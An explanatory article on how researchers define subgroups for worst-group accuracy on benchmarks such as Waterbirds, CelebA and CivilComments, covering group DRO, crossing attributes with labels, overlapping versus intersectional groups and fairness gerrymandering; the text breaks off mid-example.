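# Defining subpopulations for worst-group evaluation on image benchmarks

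## Groups, subpopulation shift and worst-group accuracy

Worst-group evaluation is a way of scoring a classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as photographs into classes. A researcher divides the test images into groups, measures the classifier's accuracy on each group, and reports the lowest figure. The usual score is average accuracy, the share of all test images that the classifier gets right. This average can be close to 100% even if the classifier is wrong most of the time about one small, recognisable part of the test set.

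The usual cause of low worst-group accuracy is a shortcut. Suppose a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and nearly all the waterbirds in its training photographs are on water. The background then predicts the label almost as well as the bird does, and is easier to learn. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the classic case, in which ordinary training produces a model that relies on the background and does badly on a waterbird in front of land. Researchers call the link between water and waterbirds a spurious correlation because it holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere.

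The *target label* is the class that the model must predict, here waterbird or landbird. An *attribute* is any other recorded property of the image, such as its background. A *group* is a subset of the data on which the researcher measures accuracy separately. In most of this literature, a group contains all images with the same label and attribute value, such as waterbirds on land.

"Subpopulation" and "domain" usually mean the same as "group", and some authors call an attribute an "environment". Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that several research communities work on the same failure under different names and mostly cite their own members. One of those names, "Clever Hans", comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues unrelated to the sums.

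### CelebA and Waterbirds

Much of this research uses two image datasets. One is CelebA, which *Beyond Identity* (2020), a study of face-recognition data, describes as more than 200,000 photographs of over 10,000 celebrities, with each photograph labeled for 40 binary attributes. In *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) built it to train a system that predicts attributes such as smiling, rosy cheeks or a pointy nose from a picture, not for worst-group evaluation. They advertised "more than eight million attribute labels", which is 40 for each of the 200,000 photographs.

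That use came five years later, when *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) took one of the forty columns, Blond_Hair, as the target label and another, Male, as the attribute. The paper calls the other hair class "dark", but "non-blond" is more exact because the column only records whether the hair is blond. In the official training split of 162,770 images, about 24% of the women and about 2% of the men are blond, so a model can predict the label fairly well from the face alone.

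Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset from an existing collection of bird photographs that comes with an outline of each bird. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, gulls and mallards, as waterbirds and everything else as landbirds. Using the outlines, they cut out each bird and pasted it onto a new background of either water (an ocean or a natural lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, they put 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The training set has only 4,795 images, 56 of which show a waterbird on land.

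Because the backgrounds in Waterbirds were controlled, its validation and test sets could be made more even, with each kind of bird appearing equally often on land and on water. CelebA consists of existing photographs of celebrities, so images of blond men could not be created to balance the groups, and its test set is about as imbalanced as its training set.

On both datasets, Sagawa and colleagues formed one group for each pair of attribute value and label value, so a set of attribute values *A* and a set of labels *Y* give |*A*| × |*Y*| groups. Two hair classes and two sexes make four groups, as do two kinds of bird and two backgrounds. The same rule gave six groups on a language task with three labels, where the attribute was whether a sentence contained a negation word. The four-group convention produces very uneven groups on CelebA: about 44% of the training images show non-blond women,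 41% non-blond men, 14% blond women and 1% blond men.

### Subpopulation shift

Rudner, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the GAP*, give a compact statement of what can go wrong between training and use. They treat the data as a mixture of groups:

$$p_{\text{train}} = \sum_{g \in G} \alpha_g \, p_g \qquad\qquad p_{\text{test}} = \sum_{g \in G} \beta_g \, p_g$$

Here $p_g$ is the distribution of images within group $g$, $\alpha_g$ is the group's share of the training data, and $\beta_g$ is its share of the test data. Each set of shares sums to one. *Subpopulation shift* means that the test shares differ from the training shares. For example, the blond men in the test data look like those in the training data, but they may make up a much larger share, and whoever trains the model does not know how large.

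Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy over all the groups. In the notation of Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, slightly adapted:

$$\mathrm{WGA}(f) = \min_{g \in G} \mathrm{Acc}_g(f), \qquad G = A \times Y$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}_g(f)$ is the share of images in group $g$ that the classifier $f$ gets right.

A classifier's accuracy on any mixture of the groups is the weighted average $\sum_g \beta_g \mathrm{Acc}_g(f)$, so it cannot fall below worst-group accuracy. It equals worst-group accuracy only if every test image comes from the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues make the same argument about the model's loss (the penalty for its mistakes that training tries to reduce), where the worst case is a maximum.

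Worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on overall accuracy for any mix of the groups the researcher defined, provided the distribution of images within each group stays the same. If the blond women in a new collection are much older than those in CelebA, the images within that group have changed, and overall accuracy could fall below the bound.

### ERM and group DRO

Most papers compare at least two ways of training. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is ordinary training, which chooses the model parameters $\theta$ to minimise the average loss $\ell$ over all the training images. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) chooses them to minimise the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss.

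$$\text{ERM:}\ \min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\ell(\theta)] \qquad\qquad \text{group DRO:}\ \min_{\theta}\ \max_{g \in G}\ \mathbb{E}_{g}[\ell(\theta)]$$

The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high loss during training, so that those groups have more influence on the parameter updates. It requires group labels for every training image, but not for the test images.

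Group DRO is not enough by itself, because a large network can fit every training image perfectly. The loss is then close to zero in every group, which leaves no worst group to improve. When Sagawa and colleagues trained their networks to that point, group DRO did about as badly as ERM. It did better than ERM once they kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. With a strong penalty on large parameters, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 37.8% for ERM and 86.7% for group DRO.

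### A worked example

The numbers below show that a model can have high average accuracy but low worst-group accuracy. The CelebA group sizes come from *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026). The accuracies come from *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) and are means over three training runs of a standard image network.

| Group | Training images | Test images | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 (44.0%) | 9,767 | 96.2% | 92.2% |
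| Non-blond men | 66,874 (41.1%) | 7,535 | 99.4% | 93.1% |
| Blond women | 22,880 (14.1%) | 2,480 | 85.3% | 93.2% |
| Blond men | 1,387 (0.9%) | 180 | 44.8% | 88.3% |
| All images | 162,770 | 19,962 | 95.6% | 92.6% |

In the ERM column, the model classifies about 19,080 of the 19,962 test images correctly, for an average accuracy of 95.6%. It misclassifies more than half of the blond men, but there are only 180 of them, so they account for about 99 of its roughly 880 errors. This group therefore has little effect on the average. Average accuracy would be 96.1% if the model got every blond man right and 95.2% if it got every one wrong, a difference of less than one percentage point.

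A classifier that labeled every photograph "not blond" would have an average accuracy of 86.7% but zero accuracy on both blond groups.

Group DRO's worst-group accuracy is 87.6%, almost twice that of ERM. (The table has 88.3% for blond men because the worst group is not the same in every run, and Alavi averages the worst figure from each.) But it makes about 590 more mistakes than ERM in total. It recognises some 270 more blond people and wrongly classifies some 870 more non-blond people as blond. Worst-group accuracy can't determine whether that is a good trade-off, because the answer depends on what the classifier is for.

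Waterbirds shows the same pattern. Alavi's ERM model correctly classifies 99.7% of landbirds on land and 74.1% of waterbirds on land, with an average accuracy of 98.0%. Alavi follows Sagawa and colleagues in weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training data, because the test set is more evenly balanced than the training set. The same model correctly classifies about 91% of the test images. This is probably why Luo and colleagues report an ERM average of 90.8% on Waterbirds when others report 97% or 98%, and it means that averages from different papers may not be comparable. Worst-group accuracy does not have this problem, since the minimum across groups does not depend on their sizes.

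### Four groups as a choice

Researchers still usually follow the 2019 convention. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) defines the CelebA groups by hair colour and gender and the Waterbirds groups by bird and background, and calls this the "standard evaluation setting". *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) applies the same four groups to vision-language models, a newer kind of system that classifies pictures from a written description of each class. Researchers extend the rule for datasets with more attributes or classes. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) uses eight groups for UrbanCars, a dataset of cars in which both the background and a nearby object can mislead the model. Garg and colleagues use 25 groups for handwritten digits in five classes and five colours.

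The four groups depend on the choice of the Male column as the spurious attribute, though repeated use can make them look like a property of the data. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) states that the blond-hair task, with gender as the spurious attribute, "naturally induces four groups". Pairing the Blond_Hair target with any of the 39 other columns would also give four groups.

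Worst-group accuracy depends heavily on how the groups are defined, even when the model and test images stay the same. When the test images for Alavi's ERM model are grouped by sex, accuracy is 94.0% for women and 98.1% for men, so worst-group accuracy is 94.0% and men seem to be the better served group. Grouping by the two hair classes gives a worst-group accuracy of 82.6%. The 44.8% appears only when the groups are pairs of sex and hair colour.

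Li and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on speech emotion recognition, scoring a single ERM model under five group definitions that each combined the emotion with a speaker attribute. Worst-group accuracy was 62.5% with two age bands and 52.6% with four. On CelebA, they swapped the target and the attribute, so that the model predicted gender instead of hair colour. The four groups contained the same photographs as before, but ERM's worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 87.2%. This second comparison is weaker evidence about grouping because it involves two models, each trained for its own task. It does show that worst-group accuracy on CelebA is hard to interpret without knowing the target and the attribute.

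Sagawa and colleagues also considered groups other than their original four. Their published code includes scripts for choosing other CelebA attributes. In an appendix, they replaced Male with the related attribute Wearing Lipstick and added four attributes they considered irrelevant: Eyeglasses, Smiling, Double Chin and Oval Face. Combined with the binary label, these five binary attributes gave 2⁶ = 64 groups of the same photographs, on which they trained group DRO. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for group DRO trained with Male and 37.8% for ERM. So training with a rough guess at the groups still did much better than ERM. Zhai and colleagues (2021), who introduced the training method DORO, changed the groups used for scoring as well, and measured accuracy on sixteen groups in CelebA.

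## Crossing attributes with the target label

Each of the sixteen CelebA groups, like each of the usual four, combines an attribute value with a label value. Including the label separates a classifier's false positives from its false negatives. Comparing women with men, for example, would be simpler, but a single accuracy figure for women would combine both kinds of mistake.

A filter for toxic online comments can make a mistake by flagging a harmless comment (a false positive) or by letting a toxic one through (a false negative). Its *true positive rate*, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of toxic comments that it flags. Its *true negative rate*, or specificity, is the share of harmless comments that it doesn't flag.

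Now split the comments that mention some identity by label. In the toxic part, the filter is right exactly when it flags a comment, so its accuracy there equals its true positive rate. In the non-toxic part it is right exactly when it leaves a comment alone, so its accuracy there equals its true negative rate. If a share $\pi_a$ of the comments that mention identity $a$ are toxic, accuracy on the whole group is

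$$\mathrm{Acc}_a = \pi_a \, \mathrm{TPR}_a + (1-\pi_a)\, \mathrm{TNR}_a$$

Many different pairs of rates give the same accuracy. Suppose that 1,000 comments mention identity A, another 1,000 mention identity B, and half of each are toxic:

| | Toxic (500) | Non-toxic (500) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that mention A | 475 right (95%) | 325 right (65%) | 800 right (80%) |
| Comments that mention B | 325 right (65%) | 475 right (95%) | 800 right (80%) |

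The filter flags 35% of the harmless comments about A but only 5% of those about B, and it lets through far more abuse aimed at B than at A. Grouping by identity alone would not show these differences, because accuracy is 80% for both identities. With four groups, one for each combination of identity and label, worst-group accuracy is 65%.

A group's accuracy always lies between its true positive rate and its true negative rate, so splitting by label can lower worst-group accuracy but never raise it. The drop can be very large when one label is rare within the group. Only 2.3% of the men in the CelebA test set are blond, so the accuracy for men is close to their true negative rate. This is why men seemed better served than women when the groups were split only by sex.

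### Sixteen groups on CivilComments

The sixteen-group design was first used on text. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets for testing models on data that differ from their training data. One dataset, CivilComments, contains about 450,000 comments on online articles. At least ten crowdworkers reviewed each comment for toxicity, and the majority vote became the target label. Crowdworkers also recorded whether the comment mentions any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. The attribute is the identity mentioned in the comment, not the identity of its author.

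Earlier research had found that toxicity classifiers tend to flag harmless comments just because they mention certain identities. To measure this, Koh and colleagues formed a toxic and a non-toxic group for each of eight identities, giving sixteen groups. The groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities. Comments that mention none of the eight belong to no group. They used sixteen groups instead of eight because equal accuracies can hide opposite errors, as in the table above.

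An earlier competition on this dataset used a more complicated score that included how well a model ranks toxic comments above harmless ones within each identity. Koh and colleagues replaced that score with worst-group accuracy after talking to the people who built the dataset. Ranking within an identity can be misleading because it assumes that the classifier can use a different threshold for each identity.

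Their results show what the split adds for one language model, which they trained with group DRO on just two groups, toxic and non-toxic. The accuracies are averages over five training runs, and the last column is calculated from the others with the formula above.

| Identity mentioned | Non-toxic comments | Accuracy | Toxic comments | Accuracy | Accuracy on both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
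| Male | 12,092 | 88.4% | 2,203 | 75.1% | 86% |
| Female | 14,179 | 90.0% | 2,270 | 73.7% | 88% |
| LGBTQ | 3,210 | 76.0% | 1,216 | 73.7% | 75% |
| Christian | 12,101 | 92.6% | 1,260 | 69.2% | 90% |
| Muslim | 5,355 | 80.7% | 1,627 | 72.1% | 79% |
| Other religions | 2,980 | 87.4% | 520 | 72.0% | 85% |
| Black | 3,335 | 72.2% | 1,537 | 79.6% | 75% |
| White | 5,723 | 73.4% | 2,246 | 78.8% | 75% |

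With eight groups, the model seems to do best on comments that mention Christians, but with sixteen, the worst group is toxic comments that mention Christians, because the model misses 31% of them. These misses barely affect the last column because fewer than one in ten comments that mention Christians are toxic.

The model wrongly flags 28% of harmless comments that mention Black people, compared with 7% of those that mention Christians. The benchmark was meant to detect this bias, but a single accuracy figure per identity would combine these errors with missed abuse.

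### Class imbalance

Crossing also makes worst-group accuracy sensitive to a rare label. A filter that never flagged anything would score zero on all eight toxic groups.

So a low score does not necessarily mean that the model is misusing an attribute. Koh and colleagues trained several models using different information about the groups. "Reweighting" here means drawing training examples equally often from each listed group. CORAL and IRM add penalties that push the model towards features that work the same way across groups.

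| Training method | Groups used in training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 92.2% | 56.0% (3.6) |
| Reweighting | label | 89.8% | 69.2% (0.9) |
| Group DRO | label | 90.2% | 69.1% (1.8) |
| Reweighting | label × Black | 89.2% | 66.2% (1.2) |
| CORAL | label × Black | 88.7% | 65.6% (1.3) |
| IRM | label × Black | 88.8% | 66.3% (2.1) |
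| Group DRO | label × Black | 89.9% | 70.0% (2.0) |

Balancing toxic and non-toxic comments, without using identity information, raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 69.2%. The best method that also used an identity reached 70.0%, but the 0.8-point difference is well within the variation between runs. The other three methods that used an identity did worse than balancing the labels alone.

Koh and colleagues chose the Black identity because, among the non-toxic groups, models did worst on comments that mention it. Grouping by this identity helped slightly on those comments but hurt on others, such as non-toxic comments that mention LGBTQ people. They also tried group DRO with 512 groups, one for each combination of the label and all eight identities, and it did about as well as the other group DRO models.

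Most of the improvement on this benchmark therefore came from addressing the rarity of toxic comments. Average and worst-group accuracy still differed by about 20 points. This gap might reflect bias, but some groups may be harder, for instance because annotators disagree more about comments on certain identities. Koh and colleagues could not check this by training a model on one group alone, because the groups were too small.

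They write that high worst-group accuracy, relative to average accuracy, implies that the model does not spuriously associate an identity with toxicity. Even if that is right, low worst-group accuracy does not imply that the model makes this association. ERM's worst-group accuracy of 56.0% mostly reflects its poor accuracy on toxic comments in general.

### From CivilComments to CelebA

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, needed groups for both datasets. They were testing a training method that concentrates on the examples with the highest loss while ignoring the most extreme ones, which are often mislabelled. For CivilComments they used the sixteen existing groups. CelebA had no official groups, so they copied the template and crossed eight attribute values with the two hair classes. These are the numbers of training images in each group:

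| CelebA attribute value | Blond | Not blond | Share blond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 1,387 | 66,874 | 2.0% |
| Female | 22,880 | 71,629 | 24.2% |
| Young | 20,230 | 106,558 | 16.0% |
| Old | 4,037 | 31,945 | 11.2% |
| Attractive | 17,008 | 66,595 | 20.3% |
| Not-attractive | 7,259 | 71,908 | 9.2% |
| Straight-hair | 5,178 | 28,769 | 15.3% |
| Wavy-hair | 11,342 | 40,640 | 21.8% |
| All 162,770 images | 24,267 | 138,503 | 14.9% |

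Zhai and colleagues print the same counts for the 269,038 training comments of CivilComments:

| CivilComments identity | Toxic | Non-toxic | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 4,437 | 25,373 | 14.9% |
| Female | 4,962 | 31,282 | 13.7% |
| LGBTQ | 2,265 | 6,155 | 26.9% |
| Christian | 2,446 | 24,292 | 9.1% |
| Muslim | 3,125 | 10,829 | 22.4% |
| Other religions | 1,003 | 5,541 | 15.3% |
| Black | 3,111 | 6,785 | 31.4% |
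| White | 4,682 | 12,016 | 28.0% |

(The shares in both tables, and the CelebA column totals, follow from their counts.)

They chose sex and age on CelebA because these are protected attributes, which research on algorithmic fairness often uses. They included attractiveness, the most subjective of CelebA's forty attributes, to cover biases of the people who labelled the photographs. They chose straight and wavy hair as possible confounding attributes, since a network that uses hair to predict its colour might also respond to its shape.

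Class imbalance needed no separate attribute, because crossing with the target label already puts the two classes in different groups. Blond people make up 15% of the training images but are in eight of the sixteen groups, and the blond group is smaller than the non-blond group in every row.

On CivilComments, every group consists of comments that mention a particular identity, so there is no group for comments that do not mention, say, Muslims. The CelebA grouping copies this scheme, except that six of its eight attribute values form opposite pairs, so every photograph belongs to a sex, an age and an attractiveness group. Many photographs also belong to a hair-texture group.

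The sixteen groups include the usual four, which are the first two rows of the CelebA table. A given model's worst-group accuracy over the sixteen therefore cannot be higher than over the four. It is lower only if the model is less accurate on one of the twelve added groups than on all of the original four.

### Four types of shift

If a low score can come from a rare label or from a misleading attribute, it helps to separate the two. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, proposed a way to do this and tested it on a benchmark of twelve datasets, SubpopBench, for which they trained more than 10,000 models. They treat an image $x$ as a combination of core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which indicate the label itself, and attributes $a$. Bayes' theorem then splits the probability of a label $y$ into three factors:

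$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

The first factor is the evidence from the core features, which is assumed to stay the same between training and test. The second is how much more common the attribute is with this label than in general, and the third is how common the label is.

If we ignore the core features, the CelebA counts give a rough idea of how large the two factors are. Men are 5.7% of the blond people in the training images but 41.9% of everyone, so the attribute factor for a blond man is 0.057 / 0.419, or about 0.14. The label factor is 0.149. Their product is about 0.02, which is the fraction of men who are blond. A model that learns these proportions starts with a low probability that anyone is blond and a much lower one for men.

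Yang and colleagues defined four basic types of shift from these factors. They also split each network into a feature extractor and a final classifier, and retrained each part on balanced data to see which kind of balancing helped. The last two columns give the resulting change in worst-group accuracy from ERM, averaged over the datasets where each type of shift dominates.

| Type of shift | What is uneven in the training data | Balanced classifier | Balanced features |
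|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute value is much more common with one label than in general | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Attribute imbalance | For the same label, one attribute value is much more common than another | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Class imbalance | One label is much more common than another | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Attribute generalisation | An attribute value in the test data never occurs in training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

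A dataset can have several types of shift at once. Yang and colleagues find spurious correlation and class imbalance in CelebA, attribute and class imbalance in CivilComments, and all three in Waterbirds. Crossing attributes with labels also reveals the fourth type, because a missing combination appears as an empty group. In NICO++, a dataset of 60 classes of objects photographed in six settings, Yang and colleagues removed from the training data every combination with fewer than 75 images, so some groups have no training images.

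They also measured how strongly the attribute and the label are associated, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each determines the other). Waterbirds scores 0.67, CelebA 0.11 and CivilComments 0.02. This fits the earlier result that balancing the labels gave nearly all of the improvement on CivilComments, where identity is only weakly related to toxicity overall and the toxic class is rare.

### Choosing a model by its worst class

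Group labels are used to select models as well as to score them. Researchers train many versions of a model with different settings, keep the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set, and score it on the test set. This is still common. For example, *ProME* (2026) builds its training groups without labels but assumes the validation set has group labels for choosing the model.

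Such labels are often unavailable. Zhai and colleagues tried three ways of choosing without them, one based on average accuracy and two on loss on the worst-off examples. They found none satisfactory and left the question open.

Choosing the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class is a simple alternative that needs only the target labels, and Yang and colleagues found that it works well. They compared fourteen selection criteria by how far the chosen model's worst-group accuracy fell below the best reached during training. Over the twelve datasets, the average shortfall was 2.4 percentage points when choosing by worst-class accuracy and 10.2 when choosing by overall accuracy. On CelebA, the shortfalls were 5.0 and 18.6 points.

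Crossing probably explains much of this success. Each class consists of crossed groups and its accuracy is an average of theirs, so a model that does very poorly on a class must do at least as poorly on one of its groups. Groups defined by sex alone would cut across the classes, so this would not be guaranteed.

Worst-class accuracy is much less useful as a final score, because it can greatly overstate each model's worst-group accuracy even when it ranks the models in roughly the right order. For Alavi's ERM model on CelebA, it was nearly twice the worst-group accuracy.

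### Grouping without the label

Some benchmarks define groups without using the label. In FMoW, another dataset in WILDS, a model sorts satellite images into 62 types of building or land use. Koh and colleagues group the test images only by region (Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania) and report accuracy for the region where the model does worst. They want a model to work about equally well everywhere, including places with few training images.

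Crossing the five regions with the 62 classes would make 310 groups, with an average of 71 of the 22,108 test images in each, and far fewer in the regions with little data. The worst-group score would then depend heavily on a few difficult or tiny groups.

Without crossing, though, a region's accuracy depends on which kinds of buildings it contains:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_r = \sum_{y} P(y \mid r)\, \mathrm{Acc}_{r,y}$$

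where $P(y \mid r)$ is the share of class $y$ among the images from region $r$. Two regions can have the same accuracy on every class and still differ overall, if one has more of the difficult classes.

For their main FMoW result, Koh and colleagues trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. ERM's accuracy was 32.3% in Africa and between 55% and 60% in every other region. They suggest that part of the gap comes from the mix of classes, since the African images include many more single residential units and far fewer recreational facilities.

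The mix probably does not explain the whole gap. On test images from before 2013, the same model scored 69.1% in Africa, higher than in Asia, Europe or the Americas. Training on images from both periods also raised worst-region accuracy on the later images to 48.6%. But accuracies by region alone cannot show how much of the gap is due to the mix.

Zhai and colleagues also used uncrossed groups on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in which the target label is whether the person reoffends within two years. The four groups are White, Others, Male and Female. ERM's worst-group accuracy is within half a point of its average on COMPAS, but about 41 points from it on CelebA. The datasets differ in many ways, so grouping may not be the main cause of this difference. The small gap on COMPAS is weak evidence of equal treatment, because the four accuracies could be nearly equal even if the model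 wrongly predicted reoffending more often for one group and wrongly ruled it out more often for another.

### Weighing the two errors

One objection to crossing, which Koh and colleagues raise themselves, is that the minimum treats false positives and false negatives alike. A website that automatically deletes flagged comments may care most about not losing harmless ones, while a website that sends flagged comments to a human moderator may prefer to catch more abuse. They point out that a developer can penalise one error more heavily in training, or move the threshold at which the filter flags a comment.

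Weighting the two rates equally also makes some errors count more than others. Among the test comments that mention Christians, one percentage point of the true negative rate is 121 harmless comments, and one point of the true positive rate is about 13 toxic ones, so a missed toxic comment counts almost ten times as much as a wrongly flagged harmless one. For comments that mention Black people, it counts only about twice as much. These weights are a by-product of how many toxic comments each identity happens to have in the data.

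This is an objection only to taking the minimum. The case for separate groups still holds, because a reader who has all sixteen accuracies can weight them in any way, which is impossible with one figure per identity.

Recent papers summarise crossed groups in other ways. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) forms four groups for each attribute, takes the lowest accuracy among them, and averages these minima across attributes. A similar average over the eight identities in the CivilComments accuracy table would be 72.7%, compared with a minimum of 69.2%.

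*Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) mainly uses adjusted accuracy, the unweighted average of the group accuracies. This average changes smoothly as the model changes, so it is easier to analyse mathematically than a minimum. In the paper's experiments, it also tends to rise and fall with worst-group accuracy. However, it can make large differences in worst-group accuracy look small. In the CelebA results of Yang and colleagues, switching from ERM to group DRO raises worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 89.0%, but adjusted accuracy only from 86.9% to 92.6%.

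None of these summaries accounts for the possibility, which Koh and colleagues mention, that some groups are noisier or harder than others. If comments about one identity are more often borderline, a filter that applies the same standard to every group will make more mistakes on those comments. Equal error rates would then require different standards for different groups, which may not be fairer.

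### Worst-group accuracy and precision

The other objection is that worst-group accuracy cannot measure *precision*, the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct. If a model calls 100 people blond and 76 of them are, its precision for blond is 76%. Everyone in a crossed group has the same true label, so a group of blond men, for example, contains nobody the model could wrongly call blond.

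Yang and colleagues report that models with higher worst-group accuracy tend to have lower worst-case precision, meaning the lowest precision across classes, not groups. They call this a fundamental trade-off. The figures below come from the setting where the training method could use group labels and they picked each model by its worst-group accuracy on the test set.

| Dataset | Method | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-class precision |
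|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ERM | 62.6% | 76.4% |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 89.0% | 61.5% |
| CivilComments | ERM | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| CivilComments | Group DRO | 70.6% | 49.6% |
| Waterbirds | ERM | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 78.6% | 70.9% |

The trade-off is considerable on CelebA. Of every 100 people the group DRO model classifies as blond, about 38 are not, compared with 24 for ERM. But on Waterbirds, both measures improve together.

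The difference probably depends on which errors the ERM model makes. On CelebA it recognises most blond people but misses many of the blond men. The easiest way to recognise more of them is to predict "blond" more often, but 87% of the test images show people who are not blond, so even a small increase in the false positive rate adds many mistakes. On Waterbirds the model relies on the background, so it mistakes landbirds on water for waterbirds and waterbirds on land for landbirds. A model that relies less on the background makes fewer errors of both kinds.

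Precision also depends on how common the label is, which the two rates do not. With a share $\pi$ of positives in the test data,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \, \mathrm{TPR}}{\pi \, \mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)(1-\mathrm{TNR})}$$

A classifier that correctly labels 90% of blond people and 90% of everyone else has a precision of 90% if half the photographs show blond people. If 13.3% do, as in CelebA's test set, its precision is 58%, but its worst-group accuracy could be the same. That stability is an advantage when nobody knows how common the label will be in use. When the developer does know, as a hospital may know what share of its patients have a disease, they should report precision at that rate alongside worst-group accuracy.

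## Overlapping groups and full intersections

Crossing an attribute with the target label doesn't settle how to define groups when there are several attributes. Zhai and colleagues describe two options, using race (White or Others) and sex (Male or Female) as their example. *Overlapping groups* take one attribute at a time, which gives White, Others, Male and Female, so a white man belongs to two groups. *Full intersections* combine a value of every attribute, which gives White Male, White Female, Others Male and Others Female, so he belongs to only one. Zhai and colleagues used overlapping groups in all their experiments.

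### How the number of groups grows

For a benchmark with $k$ binary attributes and two labels, overlapping groups pair each of the $2k$ attribute values with each label, which gives $4k$ groups. Full intersections pair each of the $2^k$ combinations of attribute values with each label, which gives $2^{k+1}$ groups.

| Binary attributes | Overlapping groups | Full intersections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
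| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 32 |
| 8 | 32 | 512 |
| 39 | 156 | about 1.1 trillion |

The last row uses every CelebA attribute except the target. Each new attribute adds four overlapping groups but doubles the number of intersections. Sagawa and colleagues trained group DRO on 64 groups, which were the full intersections of five attributes with the label.

Zhai and colleagues define sixteen CelebA groups by sex, age, attractiveness and hair texture (straight or wavy). CelebA records straight and wavy hair in separate columns, and a photograph can have neither mark, so these groups leave out some images, unlike a full intersection of four binary attributes. The straight-hair groups contain 33,947 training images and the wavy-hair groups 51,982, so at least 76,841 of the 162,770, or 47%, are in neither. A model could do badly on these images without this affecting the results for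 any of the sixteen groups.

Full intersections would need groups for the images with neither hair value. Adding "neither" as a third value would give 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 combinations of attributes, and 48 groups after crossing with the label. If some photographs have both hair values, a fourth value brings the total to 64.

### Splitting a group never raises the minimum

Divide a group $g$ of $n$ images into parts $g_1, \dots, g_m$, so that each image is in exactly one part, and let $n_j$ be the number of images in part $g_j$. The correct predictions in the parts add up to the correct predictions in the group, so

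$$\mathrm{Acc}_g = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{n_j}{n}\, \mathrm{Acc}_{g_j} \;\ge\; \min_j \mathrm{Acc}_{g_j}$$

The weights $n_j/n$ sum to one, so the weighted average cannot be smaller than its smallest term. This also applies when a group is split by label, as in the toxicity example.

Each overlapping group is made up of full intersections. For example, the group of blond men is made up of young blond men and old blond men. For any model and test set, worst-group accuracy therefore cannot be higher over the full intersections than over the overlapping groups. The two can be equal only if the model is equally accurate on every part of the worst overlapping group. This is rare in real data, if only because of chance variation in small groups, so the size of the drop after splitting matters more than the fact that there is one.

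There is a limit to the drop, because a part cannot contain more mistakes than the whole group. If a part makes up a share $s$ of the group, then

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{part}} \ge 1 - \frac{1-\mathrm{Acc}_g}{s}$$

If a group has 90% accuracy, a subgroup containing half its images must have at least 80% accuracy, but one containing a tenth of them could have zero.

### A failure that overlapping groups miss

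Suppose a classifier detects whether people are smiling, and the test set has 1,000 people who are smiling and 1,000 who are not. It is right about 95% of the people who are not smiling, whatever their sex and age. These are its results on the people who are smiling:

| | Young | Old | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 48 of 50 (96%) | 440 of 450 (98%) | 488 of 500 (98%) |
| Men | 440 of 450 (98%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 455 of 500 (91%) |
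| Both sexes | 488 of 500 (98%) | 455 of 500 (91%) | 943 of 1,000 (94%) |

Worst-group accuracy is 91% with overlapping groups and 30% with full intersections. The classifier misses most smiling old men, but they are only a tenth of the smiling men and a tenth of the smiling old people, so these errors have much less effect on the accuracy of those larger groups.

This matters when attributes combine differently in use than in the benchmark. A new collection of smiling people, half old men and half young women, would have the same shares of men and of old people as the smiling people in the table, but the classifier's accuracy on it would be 63%. Someone who had checked only the overlapping groups would have no warning of this.

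### Fairness gerrymandering

A classifier can look fair on every group in a short list and still treat some combination of those groups very differently, whether or not anyone intended it. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

In their example, half the population is black and half white, half are men and half women, and race and sex are independent. The classifier gives a positive decision to black men and white women and to nobody else:

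| Share given a positive decision | Black | White | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Women | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

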